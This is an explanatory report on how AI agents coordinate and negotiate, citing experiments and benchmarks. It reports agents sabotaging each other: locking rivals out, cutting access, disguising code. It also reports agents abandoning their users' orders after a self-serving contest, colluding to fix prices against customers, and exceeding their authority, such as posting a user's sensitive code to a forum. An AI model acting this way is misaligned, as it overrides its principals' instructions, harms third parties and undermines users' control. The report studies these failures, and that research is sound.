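Some people expect teams of agents to coordinate better simply because their models get stronger. They reason that a stronger model should interpret vague instructions more accurately, predict its partner's actions better, and see sooner that both sides lose from a long fight. Others think coordination is a disposition separate from capability, so that an agent may understand its partner perfectly and still not ask, share or back down unless developers train it to, or institutions such as reputation systems and courts give it a reason to.

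Stronger models also get better prices for their principals, so greater ability can help an agent win a conflict as well as settle one.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether more capable models coordinate better, using an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model had orders to migrate the same Python backend (the part of a program that runs on a server), each to a different language. At the start, none knew about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

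At first, an agent could see only that somebody kept undoing its work. Agents on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own versions and sabotaged the others', for example by shutting down rival programs, cutting off other agents' access and disguising their own code. Each step gave the other agents more reason to think they had an enemy. The agents were right that somebody was deliberately replacing their work, but wrong about the motive, since every agent was only following its user's orders.

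Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a withdrawal, all but one agent refused to continue. In a truce, all three agents agreed on a way to end the conflict. The remaining runs were still unsettled after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, with dozens unsettled for each model. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

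Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% suggests. Agents running on Mythos models often locked the other agents out first, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic concludes that willingness to cooperate is separate from other abilities, and that a more capable model can use force sooner. If the backend had been serving real customers, the lockout could have caused damage before the truce.

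The fighting stopped when agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. In many of these runs, they undid their sabotage, left notes apologising and explaining the conflict, and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers stopped following their users' orders. One agent planned to propose measures that would look neutral but favour its own language.

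The backend could end up in only one language, so recognising the conflict couldn't satisfy all three users, but it did remove the main reason for the sabotage. Telling the agents about each other's orders at the start might therefore have prevented much of the fighting, even with the older models.

### Facts that only one agent knows

In a hidden-profile test, the facts known to the whole group favour the wrong choice, while facts known only to individual members favour the right one. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know that the first candidate has more experience, and each knows of a different serious problem with that candidate's record. If they discuss only what they all know, they will choose the wrong person.

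Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices like this about hiring, investments and property, and ran 400 discussions per model. The right option won a majority in about 85% of discussions with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

An agent can't solve this problem just by trusting its teammates more, because that would make it easier to fool. In a separate test, an agent used reports from four scouts to make decisions such as choosing a route. One scout lied, and nobody had warned the agent that this could happen. Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Mythos 5 was therefore better both at accepting a lone agent's true report and at rejecting a false one. This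 is some of the best evidence that stronger models coordinate better without special help.

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 11 models from seven providers. They wrote 32 types of puzzle that one agent could usually solve alone, then split the information between two copies of the same model. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when working in pairs, and the strongest lost much less. However, the chart ranks the models by their average loss, not by an outside measure of capability, so the steady decline is weaker evidence than it seems that more capable models coordinate better.

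Pairs that failed tended to make up facts, fail to ask each other questions, answer without combining what they knew, or accept an answer without checking it. Telling the models to avoid all four mistakes recovered about 38% of the loss, so they could evidently avoid some of them but often didn't until prompted. Anthropic similarly concluded that its own models understood in the abstract that a source may have its own motives but didn't reliably act on this.

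Success on office work also falls sharply when agents work in teams. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took questions about contracts, company filings, medical papers and software, and identified the smallest set of facts needed to answer each one. Dividing these facts among a team lowered success by 22.9 percentage points, averaged over eight models, compared with giving them all to one agent. When the team also had to find the facts in longer documents, success fell by another 19.9 points. A model's success rate when working alone wasn't enough to predict how much it would lose in a team.

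### Avoiding conflict by working apart

Agents can also avoid interfering with each other by interacting very little. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. They shared a code repository, in which agents propose changes that are then merged into the main version. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

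Newer models merged most of their changes. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, this was largely because the typical agent kept to its own files and wrote nearly everything in them. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code. Sonnet 5 was the newest of the five models, but Mythos Preview belongs to a more capable class, so capability alone doesn't explain Sonnet 5's result.

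The merge rate is a poor measure of the quality of the work. All the games were bad, whichever model the agents used, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

Working separately makes sense when the parts of a job don't depend on each other. In another test, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws and Opus 4.8 agents found 41. But Mythos Preview agents working separately needed about as much computation per flaw as those with the forum, in the parts of the code that both groups covered. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 therefore probably came more from skill at finding flaws than from coordination.

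*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested jobs that do require agents to depend on each other. Its 100 tasks take place in a role-playing game and need between 3 and 20 agents with different skills. In one task, miners supply a smelter, which supplies smiths. The study used smaller or older models, so its results are weak evidence about today's best models.

| Model | Tasks completed | Messages per task | Actions that contributed, in successful runs |
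|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 11.0 | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 26.6 | 65% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 44.1 | 57% |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 7.5 | – |

In successful runs, most actions were useful. Shu and colleagues emphasise that fewer than a third of even the best model's actions contributed to success, but this average includes failed tasks, in which every action counts as wasted.

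A single Gemini 3 Flash agent that took on all the roles completed 28.6% of tasks, fewer than the team did. In contrast, Khatua and colleagues found that one coding agent did better than two. The team's success rate rose to 60% when one agent read every message and coordinated the work. The remaining failures suggest that agents also had trouble planning a long job, which better communication wouldn't fix.

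### Other explanations for the trend

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models, or models that reason for longer, coordinate better. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-oss-120B did much better than the smaller GPT-oss-20B at dividing items with another player without discussion, but that more reasoning didn't help. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) finds that coordination doesn't improve steadily with size, even within one family of models.

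In the information-sharing game that Yadav and colleagues designed, o3 did much worse than the less capable o3-mini. Across all eight models, the correlation between a public capability rating and success was only 0.16. But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link in either direction is still possible.

Newer models also differ from older ones in their training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. In repeated games, models cooperated less when they could see more of the past rounds, and post-training made this decline steeper in six of the seven model families tested. A developer can therefore make a model more useful but less cooperative. Training could also make a model more cooperative, so the good results with Mythos 5 could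 come from its training as well as its greater capability.

### Training agents to share information

Developers can train coordination directly, but a reward for the team's final answer doesn't show which messages helped. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, solve this with a simple game. Each agent sees part of a table that rates four options on five attributes, and the team must find the option with the highest total. Software can calculate how likely each agent should think it is that each option is the best, given what that agent has seen. The value of a message is then

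V = Σᵢ [log₂ Pᵢ(correct option after the message) − log₂ Pᵢ(correct option before it)]

where i runs over the agents that receive it. If a message raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, it is worth one bit for each, or two bits in total. Repeating a known fact is worth nothing, and inventing one brings a penalty. A question earns a reward based on how much a truthful answer would help.

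After this training, Qwen3-8B's score on a hidden-profile benchmark rose from 64% to 75%. Rewarding only the final answer raised it to 67%. All three small models that Chen and colleagues trained improved on all seven tasks they hadn't seen before, by about four points on average. The agents ignored their teammates less often but withheld information as much as before. Each team consisted of copies of one model, so these gains may not carry over to new partners.

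Park and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on financial questions in teams of up to eight agents. For one of the two question sets, the training teams had only two or three members, but success in new teams of four still rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. To find out why, the researchers gave the trained agents' conversations to the untrained model and asked it for the final answer. The untrained model did as well as the trained one, so training had improved the agents' discussions rather than their ability to draw an answer from them.

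Training a coordinator on contracts carried over less well when its team reviewed merger agreements, which it hadn't seen in training. The coordinator still questioned every member of the team, as it had learned to do, but its score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together may come to rely on each other's habits, or one may leave the work to the other. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training in a simple cooking game produced a pair with one idle cook in all 30 runs. Idle cooks from two different pairs would get nothing done if they were paired with each other.

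Their remedy is to train each agent with an imagined partner that tries to make it fail, while staying fairly close to how the real partner behaves. The agent chooses its strategy x to maximise

min over q of [U(x, q) + (1/τ) · KL(q, p)]

Here p is the real partner's strategy and q is the imagined partner's. U is the agent's expected result, and KL measures how far q departs from p. A larger τ lets the imagined partner behave worse. An agent that leaves all the work to its partner will do badly if the partner does little, so the agent learns to do its share.

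Qu and colleagues trained small Qwen models to coordinate as they debated school mathematics problems in pairs. When they paired models that hadn't trained together, both partners gave the right answer 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points more often than with ordinary training. When the partner was a Llama model with no such training, the Qwen agent's accuracy was 1.7 to 8.5 points higher. This is direct evidence that training for coordination can carry over to unfamiliar partners. But the largest model had only four billion parameters, and the partners had no reason to mislead each other.

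Training with varied partners also helps agents coordinate. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a foraging game played by agents that don't use language models. With new partners in new surroundings, agents whose training had varied both partners and surroundings did about twice as well as agents whose training had varied only the surroundings.

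A few trained agents may change how untrained ones behave. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), adding one Qwen agent trained to cooperate raised cooperation among Llama agents from 65% to 92%. Mistral agents were harder to influence, but with three trained agents, cooperation reached at least 85% in both groups.

### Copies and strangers

Most of the evidence that stronger models coordinate better comes from copies of one model. Copies reason alike, and *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that this helps when they benefit from making the same choice and hurts when they need to take different roles. Similar reasoning should help with a truce, because every agent has to agree to it. Once one Mythos 5 agent works out that the others are only following orders, its copies will probably work it out too, but a different model might keep fighting.

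Games between different models suggest that model size affects cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. Every pairing of a larger model with a smaller one ended in mutual betrayal, because the smaller model betrayed its partner and the larger one betrayed it in return.

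Partners with a shared goal do better. Sun and colleagues paired GPT-4.1-nano, a weak model, with three stronger ones. The table gives average scores on the study's puzzles, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Stronger model | Two copies of the stronger model | Mixed pair | Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

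The stronger model made up for much of its partner's weakness, but did worse than it would have with a copy of itself. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), mixed teams playing the cooperative card game Hanabi also scored higher than teams of only the weaker model and lower than teams of only the stronger one. Partners that haven't trained together can agree to follow the same conventions, as people who play Hanabi often do. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) describes coding agents that turn a written description of such conventions directly into a program that follows them.

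The trend is therefore encouraging for agents that share a goal, and for copies of the newest Claude models even when their orders conflict. It doesn't show whether strong models from different companies would settle a conflict between their orders, or whether the improvement came from greater capability or different training.

A larger version of the incompatible-orders experiment could answer both questions. Each developer would supply several models of increasing capability, each with and without coordination training. Every model would face the same unfamiliar partners, some of them weaker and some quick to use force. A truce would count as a success only if no agent had locked another out before it.

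If success rose steadily with capability and training for coordination made little difference to the strongest models, developers could expect coordination to improve without that training. If models without it stopped improving, or only got faster at locking others out, while equally capable models with it settled their conflicts, developers would have to train models to coordinate. Developers would need to take part in the comparison, because outsiders can't tell how much coordination training a released model has already had.

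## Whom a negotiating agent should serve

Agents can settle a conflict on terms their users would reject. In Anthropic's experiment, where agents had incompatible orders, some agents ended the fighting with a contest, and the losers abandoned the jobs their users had given them. The people who build and test negotiating agents disagree about whom an agent should serve, and the answer determines whether those agents did well.

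### Loyalty, the common good and honest dealing

One answer is that an agent should get the best deal it can for its principal. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of negotiating agents from May 2026, compares them to lawyers, estate agents and financial advisers, who owe their clients care, loyalty and confidentiality. The best argument for this view is that the principal can't watch every exchange. If the buyer's agent decides that the supplier deserves $9,500 for the 400 parts when it could have paid $9,000, it gives away $500 of the buyer's money. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) warns that agents in such conflicts tend to reveal too much too early, give way too easily, and prefer a bad agreement to none, and it proposes further training as a remedy.

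Others judge agents by how well the whole group does. *CalBench* (2026) scores calendar assistants on how much inconvenience their meetings cause in total, how fairly they share it, and how much private information they reveal. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) checks whether the plan two agents agree on fits both people's private conditions. This approach suits colleagues who have to keep working together. It also avoids waste like that in the order, where two agents lost 40 of the 140 available points by splitting every issue evenly. But somebody has to decide who belongs to the group and how much each member counts. Serving the group can also conflict with confidentiality. In *CalBench*, some agents that revealed little shared the inconvenience unfairly because they hadn't said how inconvenient each meeting time would be.

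A third answer is that the agent should pursue its principal's interests without deceiving the counterpart or treating it unfairly. Anthropic's guidance takes this position, telling Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side but not to represent it. Supporters argue that a principal shouldn't be able to get an agent to do what would be wrong for the principal to do in person. Both sides also benefit if they can believe each other's statements. But fairness is much less clear than honesty, because reasonable standards of fairness can favour different deals.

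### Learning from lawyers and brokers

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the report, attributes this to two people with knowledge of the company. Anthropic declined to comment. According to one source, the company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Another idea is for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

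A negotiating agent is only partly like a lawyer. A law firm normally refuses to represent both sides of a dispute, but the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent may well run on the same AI model.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how much an agent's attitude to its counterparts matters. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. Colliander reports that 201 people took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus made six times as much difference.

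*未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that some of the considerate agents accepted books their own users had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. A user who wanted everyone to get a book might approve, but one who didn't would have reason to complain.

Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, and less because of how they traded. After the chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Still, even a perfectly loyal agent is little use if it misunderstands what its user wants. The researchers point out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. AI agents may need similar certification,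 as well as a test of whether they have understood their client.

Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run a much larger study, with more than 180,000 negotiations over matters such as jobs and rental contracts. Colliander reports that warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents do better when they care about the other side's results, because an agent can be friendly and still refuse to lower its price.

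### Agreements at somebody else's expense

In the contest that Anthropic describes, one agent had orders to use Rust, another Go and a third TypeScript. The Rust agent proposed comparing how well the program performed in each language, an idea it called "self-serving but genuinely principled" in its notes. Rust won the comparison, and the other two agents gave way.

Someone who puts the group first could defend choosing the fastest program, since only one language could win. But the users might have cared more about something else. A company might want TypeScript, for example, because its staff already know it. In many other truces, the agents stopped and asked a human to decide, which ended the conflict just as well.

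In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents served their principals but harmed the customers. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price of 10, and tried to maximise their own profits. Customers in such a market normally choose the cheapest seller, so sellers have a reason to undercut each other until the price is barely above cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent explained that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

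Even without any direct channel, the agents used a public list of prices to match each other to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices is weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, since sellers that compete down to cost also end up charging the same. Prices that stayed well above 10 would be a clearer sign of collusion.

Collusion is a problem for the view that an agent should simply be loyal, because it is an effective way to raise a principal's profit. A duty to be honest with counterparts doesn't prevent it, since the rival sellers were open with each other and the people who lost out weren't part of the conversation. To rule out collusion, an agent needs some duty to people outside the deal. Collusion can also hurt the sellers, since price-fixing is illegal in many countries and a company could be fined for an agreement it didn't know its agent had made.

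### Agents that give too much away

Microsoft Research tested the opposite problem, an agent that fails to defend its user's interests. In the calendar tasks, an assistant receives a meeting request from another person's agent. The assistant has a score from 0 to 1 for how much its user likes each time slot, and the other agent has exactly the opposite preferences. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the first request always clashes with something. In the marketplace tasks, a buyer's agent negotiates the price of one product with a seller's agent whose opening price is above the buyer's maximum.

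The benchmark has two scores. Outcome optimality is the share of the available value that the agent gets for its user. If the buyer would pay up to $10,000 for the 400 parts and the supplier would accept $8,000, a price of $9,800 gives the buyer's agent a score of 0.1. Due diligence is the share of the agent's decisions that match those of a simple program designed to act as a competent advocate would. The program gathers information before acting, starts with its user's favourite option, and accepts a worse option only after trying the better ones. This score helps to separate skill from luck, since a careless agent may receive a good first offer by chance.

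Microsoft Research scores the outcome and the process of each task, and counts a score of at least 0.5 as good. It calls the agent "robust" if both scores are good, "lucky" if only the outcome score is good, "ineffective" if only the process score is good, and "negligent" if neither is good.

| Model | Calendar tasks | Marketplace tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Robust in 90% | Ineffective in about 90% |
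| GPT-4.1 | Robust in 63% | Negligent in 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | Robust in more than 50% | Ineffective in about 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Robust in more than 50% | Ineffective in about 90% |

The agents nearly always arranged a meeting or closed a sale, but in the marketplace they gave almost all of the value to the seller. Telling them to consult every source and push for the best result barely helped GPT-4.1. It helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace.

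The counterpart was always Gemini 3 Flash, so when a buyer's agent running on that model lost nearly everything, it lost to a seller's agent running on the same model. The model could evidently bargain hard, so something about the buyer's position must have put its agent at a disadvantage. The seller always made the first offer, which may partly explain the result.

These scores also assume the loyal advocate's view. One side can score 1 only if the other scores 0, so an agent that proposes an even split gets no credit for fairness. Microsoft Research acknowledges that pushing too hard for a meeting time can damage a relationship, for example with a senior executive, and that the benchmark doesn't measure this. The benchmark is better evidence that agents are weak advocates than that they should bargain as hard as possible. An agent that gives away the buyer's money because it bargains badly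 isn't being fair, since the buyer never chose to be generous.

### Acting without permission

Even a loyal agent has authority to do only what its principal has permitted, even if it thinks doing more would help. That may be much less than it is able to do. The buyer's agent may have the password to the purchasing account so that it can check old orders, but that doesn't give it permission to place new ones. Ordering parts without authority can also harm the supplier, which may load a truck for a customer that never agreed to buy anything.

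Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents respect such limits. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing it, and the specific actions the agent had no authority to take. In one task, a user lets the agent look through a forum for help with a programming error, and the agent posts some of the user's sensitive code there under the user's name.

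The software left the forbidden actions possible by design, to test the agents' own restraint. A simulated user answered questions but never volunteered where the limits were. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, attempted every task once, for 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol set-up to 26.6% for one GLM 5.3 set-up.

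| Comparison | Rate of exceeding authority | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | No |
| Forbidden action causes direct harm, or doesn't | 17.9% or 20.8% | No |
| Malicious message or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% | Yes |
| Agent asked the user before finishing, or didn't | 14.0% or 21.6% | Yes |

(The second and third rows come from matched pairs of tasks.)

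In 19.1% of the completed runs, the agent also took a forbidden action, so finishing the job did not show that an agent had behaved well. The ordinary pressures came from sources such as the user's settings, old notes and messages from other people. Agents resisted these less well than they resisted messages planted to mislead them, perhaps because developers have trained models to watch for attacks.

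Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from cases where an agent had already overstepped, so the 19.2% doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday work. The figure also excludes any overstepping that wasn't on the list for that task. Agents that asked had 40% lower odds of exceeding their authority after adjusting for the model, harness, effort and type of work. The benefit of asking is still uncertain, because those agents may also have been more careful in other ways. An experiment that made some agents ask and prevented others from asking would show how much asking helps.

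By this standard, the agents that lost the performance contest also exceeded their authority. Their users had told them to move the program to a particular language and had not told them to settle the choice of language by contest.

### What a signed mandate proves

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 but tells it not to buy one. The agent orders a shirt anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the payment service's records show a charge, and the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy. All are accurate, but nothing connects them. The retailer never saw the instruction, and it accepted the order because the user had authorised the agent to use the account weeks earlier.

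Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to connect such records through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has authorised. The signer's software signs the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. In Google's original 2025 design, a user who is present signs a mandate for the exact items and price. A user who will be away signs one in advance that restricts what the agent may buy, with limits such as a maximum price and a deadline. The payment network receives a separate mandate showing that an agent was involved.

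For the parts order, the production manager could sign a mandate for 400 parts, arriving within ten days, for no more than $10,000 including freight. The supplier's software could check the mandate before accepting the order, and would then be able to reject an order for $12,000. If a dispute followed, both companies could prove what the manager had authorised.

They couldn't prove that the buyer's agent had understood it. Suppose the manager says, "Get them here quickly, but don't pay for air freight," and the agent drafts a mandate for "400 parts, expedited, up to $10,000". The manager takes "expedited" to mean a guaranteed place on the next truck and signs. The agent then finds cheap parts and sends them by plane for a total of $9,900. The signature is genuine and the order is within the limit, but the manager hasn't got what they asked for, because the mandate recorded the agent's misunderstanding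 of the request.

Fortune's article recommends keeping the original request alongside the structured version, and showing the user the structured version before the agent starts. This would have helped the manager only if the mandate had included a field for the type of transport. Mandates also cover only the actions that somebody checks against them, so a spending limit wouldn't have stopped an agent from posting code on a forum.

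The AI AGENT Act, a bill US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. But it wouldn't expressly require a single chain of evidence linking the user, the agent, the retailer and the payment service.

### When the other side misreads a term

The three answers lead to different actions when an agent notices that its counterpart has made a mistake. Suppose the supplier's agent offers the 400 parts for $9,100, plus $400 for delivery by truck. The buyer's agent replies, "Good, that beats the $9,400 we were quoted elsewhere, including freight." It has misread the price as including delivery, but the total is $9,500, so the buyer would do better with the other firm. The supplier's agent could keep quiet and let the buyer accept.

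The supplier would accept as little as $8,000 for the parts, excluding freight. The table shows what each side would gain, with the buyer's gain measured against the $9,400 quote.

| What the supplier's agent does | Supplier's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet, and the buyer pays for freight | $1,100 | –$100 |
| Keeps quiet, but the supplier ends up paying for freight | $700 | $300 |
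| Corrects the mistake, then cuts its price to just under $9,000 | Just under $1,000 | Just over $0 |
| Corrects the mistake, reveals its lowest price and splits the gains equally | $500 | $500 |

A loyal advocate might keep quiet to make an extra $100. But if the buyer disputes the bill, the supplier may have to pay the $400 for freight. Silence is worth more than honesty only if the chance of that is below 25%, and that calculation leaves out the next order, which an angry buyer may place elsewhere. A court might also side with the buyer if it learned from the log that the supplier's agent had known about the mistake. So a loyal agent will often have good reason to speak up, but only because silence could cost its principal money. It would have no such reason if the buyer were certain to pay and never find out.

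Which choice is best for the group depends on how the agent measures the group's good. All four outcomes produce a total gain of $1,000, so an agent that cares only about the total has no reason to object to staying silent, unless it also counts the time and trouble of a dispute. An agent that wants equal gains would choose the last row. That choice would cost the supplier nearly $500 more than correcting the mistake, and few suppliers would choose an agent that did this without their permission.

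An honest advocate would correct the mistake and keep bargaining, but it wouldn't have to reveal its lowest price. The correction costs the supplier a little over $100, and the two companies then agree to the same deal.

This answer is the most convincing here because the mistake is about the supplier's own offer. A duty to correct mistakes about anything else is harder to defend. If the buyer's agent wrongly believed that the parts were scarce, the supplier's agent could reasonably leave it to do its own research, so long as it didn't encourage the belief. Other cases fall in between, such as when a buyer orders a part that the supplier knows won't fit its machine. An instruction to "be honest and fair" doesn't settle these cases, so developers will need more specific rules or many examples.

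### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Much of the argument over loyalty is about consequences, which researchers could test. They could let agents trade repeatedly, with some instructed to correct counterparts' mistakes and others to exploit them, and compare their principals' profits over a year of orders. If honesty paid, loyal advocates would have little reason to oppose it. *Project Swap* found that being considerate left traders only slightly worse off, but they were colleagues exchanging books, and considerate agents might lose more in a market where rivals compete for large contracts. Similar experiments could show which instructions prevent collusion, and how often an agent can consult its user before the interruptions outweigh the benefits.

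If staying silent would definitely be more profitable, whether the supplier's agent should correct the mistake depends on how much the buyer's interests ought to count. No experiment can settle that, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it. The same is true of who belongs to the group and whether a user should be allowed to order an agent to be ruthless.

Unequal agents raise both kinds of question. Colliander quotes Vaccaro's concern that powerful models could give skilled representation to people who could never afford it, but could also widen the gap if mainly the wealthy have access to the best ones. Researchers can measure that gap, as in Project Deal, where people with weaker agents lost money without noticing. But measurement can't settle whether a strong agent should hold back against a weak one, or whether someone else is responsible for giving the other side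 a better agent.
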